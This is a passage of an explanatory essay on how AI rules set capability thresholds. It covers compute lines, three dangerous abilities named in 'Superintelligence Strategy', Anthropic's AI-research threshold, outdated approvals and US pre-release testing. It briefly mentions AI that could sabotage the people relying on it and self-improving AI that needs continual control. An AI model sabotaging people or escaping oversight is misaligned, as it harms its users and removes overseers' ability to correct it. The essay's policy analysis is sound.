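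A company can work out before training starts whether a model will cross one of these lines, which it can't do with any definition of AGI. But computing power is only an indirect measure of ability, and the relationship between them changes as algorithms improve. Suppose a model with some dangerous skill takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today, and better algorithms cut the requirement to a third every year. After two years, an equally skilled model would take about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations. It would still be above the European line but would now fall below the Californian one, despite being just as dangerous.

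The strongest new models will probably stay above both lines, because developers keep spending more on training. The lines miss small developers whose models catch up with what the leaders' models could do two years earlier. A revenue threshold also exempts many of these developers.

### Three abilities in place of AGI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang prefer to watch not for "AGI" but for three dangerous AI skills: virology, cyberattack and autonomous AI research. Each does a different kind of harm, so a government can prepare a specific response to each, which it can't do for "AGI".

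An engineered virus spreads by itself, while a treatment takes time to develop, so attackers have the advantage. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had limited expertise when it released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. A similar group with an AI virologist could do far more harm. Attackers also have the advantage against power grids and waterworks, which often run old software that operators can't easily stop and repair. Hendrycks and his co-authors want to keep AI that could help with either kind of attack away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, protecting trained models from theft and building in safeguards against misuse.

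"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) treats autonomous AI research as a danger mainly from states and large companies. It describes a scenario with 10,000 copies of a world-class AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times as fast, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. The paper proposes deterrence, with rival states threatening to sabotage any such project by cyberattack or even by striking data centres.

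This is a better basis for rules than AGI because it ties each restriction to a reason. A narrow system that was brilliant at virology would need precautions that would be unnecessary for an AI that met every definition of AGI but knew little virology. But a short list can miss dangers. An AI that was exceptionally good at manipulating people, for example, might not trigger any of the three. The term "AGI" covers dangers that nobody thought to list, but only because it is vague about when it applies.

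The line between safe and dangerous skill can also be vague. By early 2025, according to the same paper, some models without safeguards already outperformed experts on many virology benchmarks. Either the virology line had been crossed by then, or it needs a harder test than a benchmark. This vagueness is a more serious problem for deterrence. A state that threatens to attack a rival's data centres has to make clear how far the rival may go in developing AI, and the paper lists defining such thresholds among the problems that have no purely technical solution.

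Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also reject the idea that countries would voluntarily halt AI development when a model crosses a hazard threshold. Armed forces want some of the hazardous abilities, such as hacking. Without a way to check on each other, each side would assume the other was continuing in secret. Defining the threshold more clearly doesn't help if no country wants to stop there.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

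AI companies have set capability thresholds for themselves and have run into the same difficulty. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has four. Two concern help with chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns AI that people rely on so heavily that it could sabotage them. The fourth covers AI that automates research, though for now Anthropic applies it only to research on AI.

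Anthropic considers the research threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The earlier rate is the fastest progress that Anthropic saw sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research.

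The policy defines "twice" the rate of progress as two years' progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, threefold from more computing power and threefold from better algorithms, it would have to grow 81-fold in a year to meet that definition.

On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. The expectation was plausible, since METR had estimated days earlier that progress at the company had roughly doubled on well-specified tasks.

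Acting on a forecast makes sense when the quantity is a rate of progress. It takes many months of data to show that the rate has doubled, and by then much of the extra progress has already happened. The Charter's "better-than-even chance" was a forecast for the same reason. But outsiders can't check a forecast as they can check a measurement, and a company has commercial reasons to skew it. It might predict faster progress to please investors, for example, or slower progress to keep regulators away.

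Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to record all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for problems, systematically test its models' alignment, and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. It thinks the whole industry should go further and be able to withstand theft by the most capable states and misuse by insiders, including chief executives, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard alone.

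Anthropic's policy was stricter until February 2026. Semafor reports that the company would have stopped training at a particular threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. One executive said the policy changed because unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic had also hoped to use the evidence from each threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act alongside it.

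A good argument for the change is that a careful company that stops may leave the lead to a careless one. This reverses the Charter's reasoning, in which falling behind a careful rival was a reason to help that rival. But in both cases, the company softened its promise as competition increased. A well-defined threshold makes it easier to tell whether a promise applies, but it doesn't make a company more likely to keep the promise when doing so hurts its business.

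### Why an approval goes out of date

Suppose a regulator approves an AI system that can complete tasks that take a person 40 hours, and lets the developer keep updating it. If the length of the tasks it can complete doubles every four months, a year later it can complete tasks that take a person 320 hours, or eight working weeks. Inspecting each finished job might have been enough of a precaution for the approved version, but the updated one can do eight times as much work before anyone checks it.

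The general formula for this growth is 2^(m/d), where m is the number of months since the test and d is the doubling time in months:

| Time since the last test | Growth if reach doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every two months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 64 times |

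The left-hand rate is slightly slower than METR's recent estimate of 3.6 months. If progress speeds up to the right-hand rate, a regulator has to test twice as often to keep its evidence as current as before. Testing also takes time. Even at the slower rate, a system that takes two months to evaluate has about 70% of the reach of the newest system by the time the results come out.

A rule based on AGI works less well than a yearly test because the threshold is crossed only once, and every stronger system after that is classified the same way. The October 2025 agreement, for example, put everything from the first AGI to a superintelligence under the heading "models post-AGI". If the first AGI is much weaker than later ones, a decision that was right for it may be badly wrong for its successors.

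Repeated testing deals with much of this, especially if the schedule depends on a system's growth rather than on fixed dates. A regulator could require a new full evaluation whenever a cheap, regular measurement shows that a system's reach has doubled since the last one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reach a similar conclusion about AI that improves itself, which they say needs continual control because no one-off solution could keep up. They also see a limit to testing, because nobody can safely run large-scale trials of the later stages of self-improvement in advance. Each evaluation is therefore good only for the systems that already exist.

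### Early access and two withdrawn models

The US government's arrangements in 2026 were closer to repeated testing than to a single approval. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). Because the framework applies to each new model, the evidence is recent. At a four-month doubling time, the frontier advances by only about a fifth in 30 days.

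The weakness is that the deadline is counted back from the public release. By then, a developer may have used the model in-house for months, including for research on its successor. Anthropic's research threshold concerns that use, so a model that no government tester has seen could meet it.

The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until 1 July, 19 days later. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. That seems right, because a framework is barely voluntary if officials can take a product off the market.

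None of this required anyone to decide whether the models were AGI. Officials could act quickly against particular systems, which neither the Charter nor the Microsoft contract would have let them do. But in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Developers therefore can't be sure which ability would get their next model withdrawn, and the public can't check whether officials hold rival companies to the same standard.
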